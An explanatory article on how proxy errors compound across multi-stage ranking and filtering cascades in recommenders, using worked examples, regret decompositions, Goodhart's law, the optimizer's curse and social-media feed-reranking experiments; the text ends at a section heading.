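# How misalignment compounds across multi-stage ranking and filtering cascades

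## What a ranking cascade is and how it can miss its goal

A ranking cascade is a sequence of scoring models that picks a few items, such as web pages, videos, products or ads, out of a very large pool. Each model scores only the items that the previous one let through and passes on the highest-scoring ones. Most big search engines, recommender feeds and advertising systems work this way. A stage is one model and its rule for which items to keep, and the items it passes on are its survivors.

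Designers usually want a cascade to select something like "videos this person will be glad to have watched". No model measures that directly, so each stage predicts an imperfect stand-in for it, such as the chance of a click. It isn't obvious how the errors combine across stages, because a later model may catch an earlier one's mistake or repeat it.

### Why systems rank in stages

Platforms rank in stages because they can't afford to run an accurate ranking model on every item. Such a model takes in many features of the user, the item and how the two relate. According to *RelayGR* (2026), a paper on serving such models at scale, an industrial recommender has to answer 99% of requests within a few hundred milliseconds, and the final ranking model has tens of milliseconds of that to score hundreds of items. Suppose it needs 30 milliseconds for 500 items. At that rate, scoring a pool of 100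 million items would take an hour and forty minutes per request. Running more machines in parallel would shorten the wait, but the platform would still have to pay for the same amount of computation.

*OneTrans-V2* (2026), a paper from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reports the computation per request in one real cascade. The lightweight filtering model performed about 4 billion operations on thousands of candidates, and the final ranking model performed about 69 billion on hundreds. The final model therefore performed about 17 times as many operations on perhaps a tenth as many items, or very roughly 170 times as many per item. This ratio is rough because each model processes the user's history once per request, however many items it scores. The first stage used the most computation, at 202 billion operations, but it covered a catalogue on the order of a billion items, so it used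 only a few hundred operations per item.

Even with the filtering, the total computation is large. Twitter reported in 2023 that one run of its recommendation pipeline took 220 seconds of processor time, spread over enough machines to finish in under 1.5 seconds on average. The company ran it about 5 billion times a day.

### One request through a real funnel

The usual cascade has four stages: retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and re-ranking. Companies rarely publish how many items pass each stage, but *RecFlow*, a dataset paper by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), reports these figures for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Kuaishou's cascade has six stages because it filters twice between retrieval and ranking and adds a short final pass.

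| Stage | Videos in | Videos out | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | about 100 million | 8,000 | 1 in 12,500 |
| Pre-ranking | 8,000 | 3,000 | 3 in 8 |
| Coarse ranking | 3,000 | 500 | 1 in 6 |
| Ranking | 500 | 120 | about 1 in 4 |
| Re-ranking | 120 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| Edge ranking | 10 | 6 | 3 in 5 |

When a user opens the app, retrieval has to find 8,000 plausible videos almost instantly. It typically uses a two-tower model, in which one network turns the user into a list of numbers, another turns each video into a list of the same length, and the score measures how well the two lists match. Since a video's list doesn't depend on the user, the system can compute it in advance. Each request then needs only a fast approximate search for the videos whose lists are nearest to the user's.

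Pre-ranking cuts the 8,000 to 3,000. Coarse ranking uses more features, but Li and colleagues still found the two-tower design the best choice for it, because 3,000 videos are too many for a heavier model. The computationally heavy network runs at the ranking stage, where the amount of computation is acceptable only because 500 videos are left. Re-ranking then chooses among 120, considering the set as a whole so that the feed is varied and meets business objectives. Six videos reach the phone, where the user watches them one at a time and may leave before the sixth.

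The retrieval model uses the least compute per video but removes by far the largest share of videos, keeping only one in 12,500. The most carefully built model in the funnel only chooses about one in four of the videos that other models have already selected.

### Scores, errors and mistakes

The formal definition is short. Number the stages 1 to S, let C_0 be the whole pool, and let f_s(i) be the score that stage s gives to item i. Then

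```
C_s = the K_s items of C_(s-1) with the highest f_s(i)
```

*UniRec* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on coordinating Kuaishou's stages, uses this definition but starts counting stages after retrieval. Each stage keeps a subset of the items that survived the previous one, so an item reaches the user only if it passes every stage. In practice, retrieval often consists of several searches that run in parallel for different purposes, with their results pooled, and the nearest-neighbour search is approximate.

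At each stage, a set of models usually predicts several things, such as whether the user will click, like or watch for long, and a fusion formula combines the predictions into a single score. Kong and colleagues give a made-up example that adds 1.5 times the predicted click rate, 2 times the predicted like rate and 3 times the predicted long-view rate. An advertising system may instead multiply the predicted click rate by the advertiser's bid. Either formula contains a judgement about how much a click is worth compared with a like or a sum of money, and that judgement can be wrong even when every prediction is right.

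Let v(i) be the true value of item i, meaning what the designers or users want from it, on the same scale as the score. The proxy error of a stage is the difference between the two:

```
f_s(i) = v(i) + e_s(i)
e_s(i) = b_s(i) + n_s(i)
```

The second line splits the error into systematic bias, b, and random noise, n. Noise would change if engineers retrained the model on a fresh sample of data, while bias would remain. Bias tends to affect recognisable kinds of items. For example, a model may overrate long videos or underrate videos from uploaders with little history.

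Errors matter only when they change which items are kept. For example, suppose a pool has eight videos, and the three with a true value of 7 or more count as good. Stage 1 keeps four videos and stage 2 keeps three.

| Video | True value | Stage 1 error | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 error | Stage 2 score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −6 | 3 | | | out at stage 1 |
| B | 8 | −1 | 7 | 0 | 8 | shown |
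| C | 7 | −1 | 6 | −3 | 4 | out at stage 2 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | shown |
| E | 4 | +5 | 9 | +2 | 6 | shown |
| F | 3 | +1 | 4 | | | out at stage 1 |
| G | 2 | 0 | 2 | | | out at stage 1 |
| H | 1 | 0 | 1 | | | out at stage 1 |

Removing a good candidate is a false rejection, which happens to A at stage 1 and to C at stage 2. Keeping a bad candidate is a false admission, which happens with D and E at both stages. Both stages score D exactly right, but it gets through because they score better videos too low. Stage 1 also has to keep at least one bad video because it has four places and only three good videos. Designers deliberately include extra places because an early stage that keeps more candidates is less likely to remove a good one.

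Recall is the share of good candidates that survive. Stage 1 keeps two of the three good videos, and stage 2 keeps one of those two. The cascade's recall is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the best video in the pool is not in the feed.

The two mistakes have different effects. *On Ranking Consistency of Pre-ranking Stage* (Gu and Sheng, 2022) describes them for a large e-commerce advertising system. When pre-ranking throws out a strong ad, the ranking model never scores it, so the results get worse. A weak ad that gets through wastes the ranking model's computation. That waste may be the only harm from an early false admission, but the user sees an item wrongly admitted at the last stage.

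### Two gaps

So far "error" has covered two quite different shortfalls. Designers tune a cascade for some outcome they can measure, the system metric, such as watch time or purchases. A stage can be bad at predicting that metric. Separately, the metric can be a bad measure of what people value. With m(i) for the metric's value on item i, the proxy error splits exactly:

```
f_s(i) - v(i) = [f_s(i) - m(i)] + [m(i) - v(i)]
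```

The first bracket is the gap between a stage and the system metric, which better models and more data can shrink. Even a perfect predictor of watch time would not change the second bracket, the gap between the metric and true value. The second bracket also has no stage index, so any flaw in watch time as a measure of value applies at every stage that engineers tune for watch time.

Kong and colleagues note that a longer video may earn more watch time because it lasts longer, whether or not people prefer it. A stage that ranks such videos first is correct by the metric. During training, they compare videos with others of similar length, which makes theirs one of the few industrial papers to address the second gap.

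YouTube moved from click rates to watch time and session length around 2011–2012, and *Agentic AI* (2026) gives two explanations. The first is that click rates rewarded misleading thumbnails and titles, while watch time seemed a more reliable sign that a video was worth finishing. The second is that more time on the site brings in more advertising revenue. It remains unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction better or favours videos that hold people's attention but that they don't value afterwards. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) raises the more general concern that behavioural data such as clicks and views disproportionately reflect quick, emotional reactions, so a model trained on them learns what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection.

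Most industrial papers measure only the first gap, because they treat clicks, purchases or watch time as the truth. In *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train all stages to maximise recall of a "ground truth" set that they define by user feedback or expert labels, and their live test measures advertising revenue (up 4.10%) and conversions (up 1.60%). The headline results are 9.74% more sales value per user for *OneTrans-V2* and 0.675% more watch time for Kong and colleagues. *MTRec* (2025) notes that users may click on a video without being satisfied with it, yet its evidence that recommendations improved is a 7% rise in viewing time. Gu and Sheng's measure doesn't use even a metric of this kind. They grade a pre-ranking model by how many of the ranking model's top-ranked items it lets through, which treats the ranking model's ranking as the truth.

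This is understandable, because a server log records every click but almost never whether the user regretted it. Some of these tests also report whether people came back, which may be closer to value. ByteDance's system raised the number of days on which users were active by 0.25%, and Kong and colleagues' raised the number of active users by 0.189%. But people also return out of habit, so this is still a behavioural proxy for value. Such results show that a cascade got better at producing its metric, but in most of them the size of the second gap is unknown.

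### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its link to the goal once somebody uses it to select or optimise. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Demski and Garrabrant, 2019, *Embedded Agency*). Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

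The regressional form is the mildest, and it affects every imperfect measure. The items with the highest scores tend to have large positive errors, so on average they are worse than their scores suggest. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a basketball team picked by height, whose players will probably be good, but not as good as their height suggests. In the extremal form, selection reaches scores so unusual that the relation between score and value, learned on ordinary items, no longer holds. The causal form arises when somebody acts to raise the measure but doesn't advance the goal, because the measure doesn't cause the goal. For example, carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. In the adversarial form, people with other aims manipulate the measure, as uploaders do when they use misleading thumbnails.

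A single pass through a cascade keeps the items that score above a cut-off without changing them. Manheim and Garrabrant show that this selection alone is enough to produce the first two forms. The other two require someone to act on the system, such as creators who adapt their videos to what the feed ranks highly.

Selecting on an imperfect score doesn't always backfire. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write a metric as goal plus discrepancy and ask what happens to the goal as the cut-off on the metric rises. If goal and discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the expected goal keeps rising with the cut-off. If the two are also independent and the goal has twice the variance, the expected goal rises by about two thirds of a point for each point on the metric. But as the cut-off rises, the correlation between metric and goal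 among the items above it shrinks towards zero, so the score becomes a worse guide to which of those items are best. They call this case benign. They also construct a case in which raising the cut-off drives the expected goal down to its minimum. In that case the discrepancy has a heavy tail (enormous values are rare but not negligible), and its largest values occur with low values of the goal. Which case a real cascade resembles depends on how its errors are distributed, and the averages that companies publish don't show this.

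### The same structure in language-model systems

Several language-model pipelines start with many candidates and filter or rank them to choose which to keep. In retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers with the help of documents it looks up, a fast search fetches many passages, a slower model reorders them, and only the top few go into the prompt. Developers who filter training data often run simple rules over billions of web pages, then score the remaining pages with a more compute-intensive classifier. A system that drafts many answers and returns the best one chooses it with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this last kind of selection could fail. If longer answers in the training data tend to be better because they are more informative, the reward model may learn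 to score length, and selecting by its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

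## Which early mistakes a later stage can repair

A later stage can undo a false admission by scoring the bad item too low to keep, but it can't undo a false rejection because it never scores the rejected item. In the eight-video example, an accurate stage 2 would have dropped the overrated video E, but no stage 2 could have brought back video A.

A false rejection can also force a false admission at a later stage. Even if stage 2 had scored every video correctly, it would still have shown D, which doesn't count as good, because it had three places to fill and only two good videos left.

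Engineers are also less likely to notice a false rejection. When a bad video reaches the feed, users skip it and the server records the skip. A good video that retrieval threw out leaves no record of how users would have responded, unless the system shows a few items that it would normally reject.

### How the misses add up

Suppose a cascade has three stages with fixed cut-off scores, and each stage would keep 90% of the good items if it scored all of them. Out of 100 good items, each stage would miss ten, and the cascade's recall depends on how much these misses overlap. If they don't overlap, the cascade loses 30 items and its recall is 70%. If all three stages would miss the same ten, its recall is 90%. If the misses are independent, its recall is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%.

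Every other pattern of overlap also gives a recall between 70% and 90%. In general, if stage s would miss a share m_s of the good items, then

```
1 - (m_1 + m_2 + ... + m_S)  <=  recall  <=  1 - (largest m_s)
```

A cascade can't have better recall than its worst stage. Replacing the third stage with a perfect one would raise recall from 72.9% to 81% if the stages made errors independently, but recall couldn't exceed 90% even if their errors were correlated.

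Engineers may instead measure each stage's recall only on the good items that reach it. Multiplying these recalls gives the cascade's exact overall recall, even if the stages' errors are not independent, which is why the eight-video example gave 2/3 × 1/2. But this measure can make a stage look better than it is. If all three stages would miss the same ten items, the second and third would each have a measured recall of 100%, because the first would already have removed everything they would miss.

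Extra stages can remove bad items that earlier stages missed. If each of three stages would wrongly pass 10% of bad items, one in 1,000 reaches the user when the errors are independent, and at most one in ten does however much the errors overlap. But each added stage can also remove good items.

### Dividing the loss between early and late stages

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, turn this asymmetry into something one can measure. In their model, several nominators (retrieval models) each propose one item from their own part of the catalogue, which is that nominator's pool. A ranker then chooses one of the proposed items to show. The user's response, such as a click or a rating, is the reward. Regret is the reward that the system misses by not showing the best item in the catalogue, and for each request it splits into two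 parts:

```
nominator regret = reward of best item in catalogue - reward of best item proposed
ranker regret    = reward of best item proposed     - reward of item shown
total regret     = nominator regret + ranker regret
```

The same split works for the eight-video example. The three best videos in the pool have a combined true value of 24, the three best that survived stage 1 have 20, and the three that the user saw have 17. The cascade therefore lost 7 points of value, 4 of them at stage 1 and 3 at stage 2. A better stage 2 could recover the 3 but not the 4. (Hron and colleagues count user feedback as the reward, so their regret covers only the gap between the stages and the system metric.)

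Ranker regret is the easier part to control. Some learning algorithms have a proven upper bound on their total regret when they work alone. For a few, such as LinUCB, the bound holds even if an adversary watches the algorithm's behaviour and chooses which options to offer it. Hron and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that a ranker with this stronger guarantee keeps it inside a two-stage system, since nominators can't do worse than a deliberate adversary. Engineers can therefore train such a ranker as if it were the only stage, without correcting for how the nominators chose its candidates.

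The guarantee is only that the ranker's choice will be nearly as good as the best item proposed, so if every proposal is poor, the ranker will still show a poor item. The large neural networks that platforms use as rankers also don't generally come with a proof of this kind. But where the guarantee holds, nearly all the regret that persists in the long run comes from the nominators.

### How a nominator can learn to propose the wrong item

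Nominators have no comparable guarantee. The user responds only to the item shown, which another nominator may have proposed, so engineers have to decide which responses each nominator should learn from. They can train it on every response ("training on all") or only on responses to items in its own pool ("training on own"). In Proposition 2, Hron and colleagues show that either method can fail where the other works. For each method, they construct a case in which the system keeps losing reward at a steady rate however much data it collects, while the other method's average loss per request shrinks to zero.

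Their simplest example has three items with mean rewards of 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Nominator 1 has only item 1 in its pool, so it always proposes that item. Nominator 2 chooses between items 2 and 3. Each item has three numerical features, but the nominators use only two of them, much as a real retrieval model uses less information than a ranker. Nominator 2 predicts an item's reward as a weighted sum of the two features, with weights w1 and w2.

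| Item | Mean reward | Features used | Prediction formula | Prediction, training on all | Prediction, training on own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not in its pool) | 1/4 | 0, −1 | −w2 | −3/8 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1, 0 | w1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 1 | w2 | 3/8 | 1 |

Training on all picks the weights that minimise the squared errors over the three items:

```
(1/4 + w2)^2 + (1/2 - w1)^2 + (1 - w2)^2
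```

The minimum is at w1 = 1/2 and w2 = 3/8. Nominator 2 therefore predicts 1/2 for item 2 and 3/8 for item 3, so it proposes item 2. The ranker receives items worth 1/4 and 1/2, so even a perfect ranker can earn at most 1/2. Showing one of the three items at random would earn 0.58 on average.

Item 1 causes the problem. Fitting it requires w2 to be −1/4, but fitting item 3 requires w2 to be 1. The third feature would resolve the conflict, but nominator 2 doesn't use it, so training produces a compromise value that makes the nominator less accurate on item 3 in order to fit an item it will never have to propose. Training nominator 2 only on its own items excludes item 1, so w2 becomes 1 and the nominator correctly proposes item 3.

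In the reverse case, four items have mean rewards of 3/4, 1, 1/6 and 7/8, and nominator 2 chooses among the last three. On the two features it uses, items 1 and 2 are identical and item 4 is their opposite, so any weight that raises the prediction for item 2 lowers it for item 4. Items 2 and 4 are both good, so they almost cancel out when the nominator trains only on its own items. It then predicts 1/16 for item 2, −1/16 for item 4 and 1/6 for item 3, and proposes item 3, the worst in the catalogue. Training on all items adds the data on item 1, which is also good and has the same features as item 2. This raises the prediction for item 2 to 7/24, so the nominator proposes item 2, the best item.

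Data from outside the pool can mislead a nominator or help it, depending on how the outside items resemble those inside on the features it uses. Collecting more data doesn't remove the error, because these predictions already assume an unlimited amount. In the terms of the previous section, the error is bias rather than noise. Hron and colleagues also construct a case where the system gets feedback only on what it shows and both methods fail, each on a different item. Adding a third nominator for the item that one method misses repairs that method, but the other still fails.

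These are tiny examples constructed to fail, and they use only linear models. They show that neither method is safe in general, but not how often real retrieval models fail in this way.

### More nominators, or a better division of the catalogue

Hron and colleagues also measured regret in simulations. In a synthetic task, an item's reward was a weighted sum of its features plus a little noise. The ranker could use every feature, while each nominator could use only a random subset. In a second task, built from Amazon product reviews, an option's reward was 1 if it correctly named a category of the product and 0 otherwise. About 11% of the options had a reward of 1.

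In both tasks, two-stage systems had much lower regret than single-stage systems that used the same limited features as the nominators. The ranker repaired false admissions by using its extra features to reject the worse proposals. On the Amazon task, adding nominators reduced total regret. Most of the regret came from the nominators when there were few of them, but with many, the proposals usually included a good item and most of the remaining regret came from the ranker's choice among them.

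This shift can happen even when the nominators choose at random. Suppose 10% of the items earn the top reward, and ten nominators each propose a random item from separate pools. The probability that all ten miss is about 0.9^10, or 35%, so the ranker receives at least one of the best items about 65% of the time.

That calculation depends on good items being common. If only one item in 1,000 were among the best, ten random proposals would include one about 1% of the time, and getting back to 65% would take more than 1,000 proposals. Kuaishou's retrieval stage keeps only one video in 12,500, so choosing at random would lose almost every good one. At that ratio, passing on more candidates helps little unless the early models are already far better than chance.

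Hron and colleagues' other remedy is to divide the catalogue better. The nominators in their examples failed because their pools and training data didn't suit the features they used. Dividing a large catalogue by hand is difficult, so the system learns the division through a mixture of experts, in which a gating model sets how much each nominator's prediction counts for a given user and item. During training, a nominator gains weight on the items it predicts better than the others do, and so comes to specialise in them.

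Hron and colleagues tested this on the Amazon data with 100 categories and ten or twenty nominators. In most settings, the learned division gave higher precision (the share of the top five recommendations that were correct) and higher recall than a random division. It did worse in some settings with little training data or very detailed item representations. The gating model could in principle reproduce any fixed division, so they attributed these failures to overfitting or to training that got stuck.

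A random division is a weak baseline, though, and they had no production system to test on. Still, better recall is the desired result, since it means the nominators lost fewer good items. Wang and colleagues train all the stages together for the same purpose.

### Re-ordering a feed after the platform has ranked it

Some researchers have measured how much a last stage could change in a real cascade, which simulations can't show. They work from outside the platforms, using a browser extension that intercepts the posts a platform sends to a user's computer, re-orders them and displays the result. The extension is an added last stage, and the platform's entire cascade serves as the earlier stages.

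*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, run on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Affective polarization is hostility towards supporters of the other party. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged those with at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds, while control groups' feeds kept their usual order.

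Participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a 100-point scale. Seeing fewer flagged posts raised the rating by 2.1 points, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. The estimates are imprecise, as both 95% confidence intervals run from almost no effect to more than 4 points.

Moving posts up was harder than moving them down. To demote posts, the extension only had to rearrange what X had sent. To promote them, it needed a supply of flagged posts, and the researchers had no access to X's inventory, the full set of posts its algorithm considers for a user. To promote posts reliably, they therefore had to add a small retrieval stage, which inserted posts from other participants' feeds, as well as a re-ranker. In an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024)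 report that demotion cut exposure to flagged posts by 91.2%, while promotion raised it by 23.1%. Part of this difference reflects their choice to insert only about one post in every 30.

*Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a guide for other experimenters by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), explains why this limit matters. If a platform selects posts for engagement, the posts that reach the browser may all be highly engaging. An extension that tries to promote, say, thoughtful posts can then pick only the most thoughtful of these. The extension can load more of the feed in advance by simulating scrolling, but the platform has already selected those posts too.

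Simon Makin reported in *Scientific American* that, after a week, it was unclear whether the effects would fade or build up. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives. Two could only re-order posts and comments, while the other three could bring in posts from outside the feed. "Bridging" in the alternatives' names refers to qualities such as compassion, curiosity and careful reasoning, or to appeal across party lines.

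| Ranker | Change to the feed | Effect on polarization | Effect on reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | re-orders | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | re-orders | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Add News | inserts news posts | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | replaces the most political posts | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | replaces posts on political and social issues | −0.011 | −0.010 |

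The effects are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those statistically significant at the 5% level. A negative number in the last column means people reported worse experiences on the platforms. Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one averaged about 40 points on the 100-point scale, and it narrowed by roughly 1.5 points.

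The extension fetched only the first 50 posts on X and Reddit and the first 45 on Facebook for the re-ordering rankers to work on, and it left adverts and posts without text where they were. Within a batch of 50, a typical post moved about 15 places.

The rankers that could bring in new posts did not reduce polarization clearly more than the two that only re-ordered existing ones. This suggests that the limited inventory was not the main obstacle. The best re-ordering ranker had about the same effect as the best of the others, without significantly worsening people's reported experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that the inserted posts may have displaced ones that users valued. Of the two re-ordering rankers, only the one that also demoted toxic posts had a significant effect, which fits the idea that a late stage is better at removing posts than at finding them. But the difference between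 those two rankers is too small to be statistically reliable.

The effects on time spent were less predictable. Across the five rankers, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, as expected if those platforms had already tuned their feeds for time spent. On X, it rose by 0.32 minutes, from an average of about three. If X tunes its ranking for time spent, its cascade was falling short of its own system metric for these users, and the researchers improved that metric while pursuing a different goal. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect on phone use is unknown.

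Other trials have replaced more than the last step of the cascade. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned US users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023 in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Stray and colleagues point out that it didn't change affective polarization, and they cite an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which a return to chronological order had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

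Researchers wrote three ranking algorithms for Bluesky, whose open design lets outsiders build feeds, and assigned 2,000 people to them for eight weeks. Northwestern University (2026) reports that diversifying the feeds reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

These trials don't separate the effects of early stages from those of late ones. Replacing a whole feed sometimes changed attitudes less than re-ordering one did, which suggests that attitudes are a poor measure of how much a feed has changed. Exposure is a more direct measure, and the re-ranker on X had a large effect on it in one direction. It removed nine tenths of the flagged posts from view, although X's cascade had selected all of them.

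### When the removed item was not a mistake

A late stage can repair a false admission only if it correctly identifies the admission as false. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that most people would expect to help. Their extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit when a classifier predicted that more than a third of readers would call them toxic. They followed 664 people for six weeks.

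The toxicity filter raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points, and loneliness by 0.34 standard deviations. Hiding a similar amount of content at random for another group had no effect on mental health, so seeing less content doesn't explain the decline. The harm was larger for people who saw more posts from peers and fewer from big accounts, and it was close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than around friends.

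Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that many of the hidden posts had helped users follow what people around them were arguing about. The classifier may have been quite accurate about which posts readers would call toxic, but it didn't measure how much a user would miss them. This is again the second gap, between a metric and what people value, and it arose in a stage the researchers had added to reduce harm.

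Stray and colleagues tested a ranker that moved toxic posts down without hiding them, and detected no effect on well-being over a longer period. This might mean demotion is gentler than removal, since a user who keeps scrolling can still find the posts, but the two trials used different questionnaires and toxicity scores. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms could label toxic posts and let users decide whether to open them, or moderate posts from peers more lightly than posts from influencers and institutions.

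## How errors combine under repeated selection

A later stage can drop an overrated item only if it doesn't overrate the same item. The benefit of a second stage therefore depends on how its errors relate to the first stage's. It also depends on how large the rare, extreme errors are. The statistician William Cochran studied selection in stages in 1951.

### One stage with random errors

Let V be an item's true value, and let E1 and E2 be the errors of two stages. Suppose all three are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Stage 1 ranks items by S1 = V + E1, and stage 2 by S2 = V + E2, so each score has a correlation of 0.71 with V. Stage 1 keeps the top 10%.

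```
S1 has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.414
cut-off for the top 10%       = 1.282 x 1.414 = 1.81
average S1 of the survivors   = 1.755 x 1.414 = 2.48
average V of the survivors    = 2.48 / 2      = 1.24
average E1 of the survivors   = 2.48 / 2      = 1.24
```

On a standard bell curve, 10% of the area lies above 1.282, and the average of that top tenth is 1.755. The last two lines follow from symmetry. V and E1 have the same distribution and the score is their sum, so on average each makes up half of a high score.

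The survivors are better than the pool by 1.24 standard deviations, but their scores average 2.48. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this kind of shortfall the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the idea, quotes their simplest example, in which three options are each worth exactly zero and each estimate has standard normal error. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With 30 such options, the highest estimate would average about 2.04.

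The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give revised figures for three options with evenly spaced values. If neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best option wins 73% of the time. If they differ by three, the disappointment is 0.07 and the best option wins 98% of the time. (The original paper had put the first of these disappointments at only 0.22, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

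Their remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average, with noisier estimates shrunk more. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published an overlapping paper a year after theirs, notes that both papers used this kind of Bayesian analysis. In the model above, shrinking halves every score. This corrects the expectation but leaves the order unchanged, so the same items survive.

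Shrinking can change the order if some items have noisier scores than others. Suppose a new uploader's video scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and an established uploader's video scores 2 with an error variance of 0.5. Their expected values are 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75 and 2/(1 + 0.5) = 1.33, so the video with the lower score is the better choice.

### What selection does to the survivors

Selection makes both scores worse guides to value among the items that remain, but it harms the first score much more.

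| Score | Correlation with value in the whole pool | Correlation with value among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| First score, V + E1 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Second score, V + E2 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The only problem with the second score is what statisticians call restricted range. Stage 1 has removed most of the poor items, so the survivors are more alike in value than the original pool, and the same amount of noise obscures the differences between them more. For the same reason, school grades predict university results less well within a very selective university.

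Selection on the first score also creates a link between value and error that didn't exist in the pool. An item survives only if V + E1 exceeds 1.81, so an item with a value of 2 can get through with a slightly negative error, while an item with a value of 0 needs an error above 1.81. The least valuable survivors therefore tend to have the largest errors in their favour.

The size of this effect follows from the difference D = V − E1, which has variance 2 and is independent of S1. Selecting on S1 doesn't change D, but it cuts the variance of S1 from 2 to 0.338. Since V = (S1 + D)/2 and E1 = (S1 − D)/2, the survivors have

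```
variance of V, and of E1      = (0.338 + 2) / 4 =  0.585
covariance of V and E1        = (0.338 - 2) / 4 = -0.415
correlation of V and E1       = -0.415 / 0.585  = -0.71

correlation of V and V + E1   = (0.338 / 2) / sqrt(0.585 x 0.338) = 0.38
correlation of V and V + E2   = sqrt(0.585 / (0.585 + 1))         = 0.61
```

The spread of E1 has shrunk as much as the spread of V, which alone would have left the first score's correlation at 0.71. It fell to 0.38 because V and E1 are negatively correlated among survivors. High value tends to go with low error, so the two partly cancel when added to form the score. The first cut did not use E2, so E2 is still unrelated to value.

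### Repeating an error or making a new one

Stage 2 then keeps the top 10% of the survivors, which is 1% of the original pool. It could rank them by the first score again, or by the second score, which has fresh error. The last two rows of the table show the results of choosing 1% of the pool in a single step with better information.

| How the 1% is chosen | Average value | Average E1 | Average E2 |
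|---|---|---|---|
| First score, then first score again | 1.88 | 1.88 | 0 |
| First score, then second score | 2.08 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| Average of both scores, in one step | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| True value, in one step | 2.67 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by the first score twice is the same as running one stage with a stricter cut-off. Value rises from 1.24 to 1.88, but the error also rises.

When the second stage's error is independent of the first's, the second stage reduces the average first-stage error of the selected items from 1.24 to 0.69, even though it has no direct information about that error. It favours high-value items, which tend to have needed less positive error to pass stage 1. It also selects for positive error of its own, and the average second-stage error (E2) of the final selection is 1.38.

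Averaging the two scores would do slightly better than using them in sequence (2.18 against 2.08), because stage 1 wrongly rejects some items whose high second score would have made up for a low first score.

### A bias that every stage shares

Real stages rarely make fully independent errors, since they are often trained on the same data to optimize the same metric. Suppose each stage's score is V + B + E, where E is noise drawn anew at each stage and B is a bias that stays the same for a given item at every stage. B might be the extra watch time a video earns just by being long. Let B also be standard normal and independent of V.

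The most that a system can get from k such scores is what it would get by averaging them all for every item. Averaging leaves V + B unchanged and reduces the variance of the noise to 1/k. If the system keeps the top 1%, then

```
average V of the selected items = 2.665 / sqrt(2 + 1/k)
average B of the selected items = the same
```

Without the bias, the 2 under the square root would be a 1.

| Number of scores | Average value, no shared bias | Average value, shared bias | Average bias of selected items |
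|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 2.18 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 2.43 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 2.54 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| unlimited | 2.67 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

No cascade that uses the same k scores and keeps 1% of items can beat these averages. Adding scores reduces noise, so the selection approaches a ranking by V + B. The selected items then have higher value but also more bias, because noise had weakened selection for both. Even with an unlimited number of scores that share the bias, the average value reaches only 1.88, the same as a single score without the bias would give.

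Among the top 1% of items by value plus bias (V + B), value and bias have a correlation of −0.82. The worst items in the final selection are mostly there because of their bias. Another stage of the same kind could not identify them; that would require a stage with a different bias or an outside measurement of value.

The gap between the system metric and true value is a bias of this kind. In this model, it removes much of the benefit of selection, but a stricter cut-off always raises the average true value of the selected items. This result depends on the model's assumption of normal distributions.

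### Why rare, very large errors matter so much

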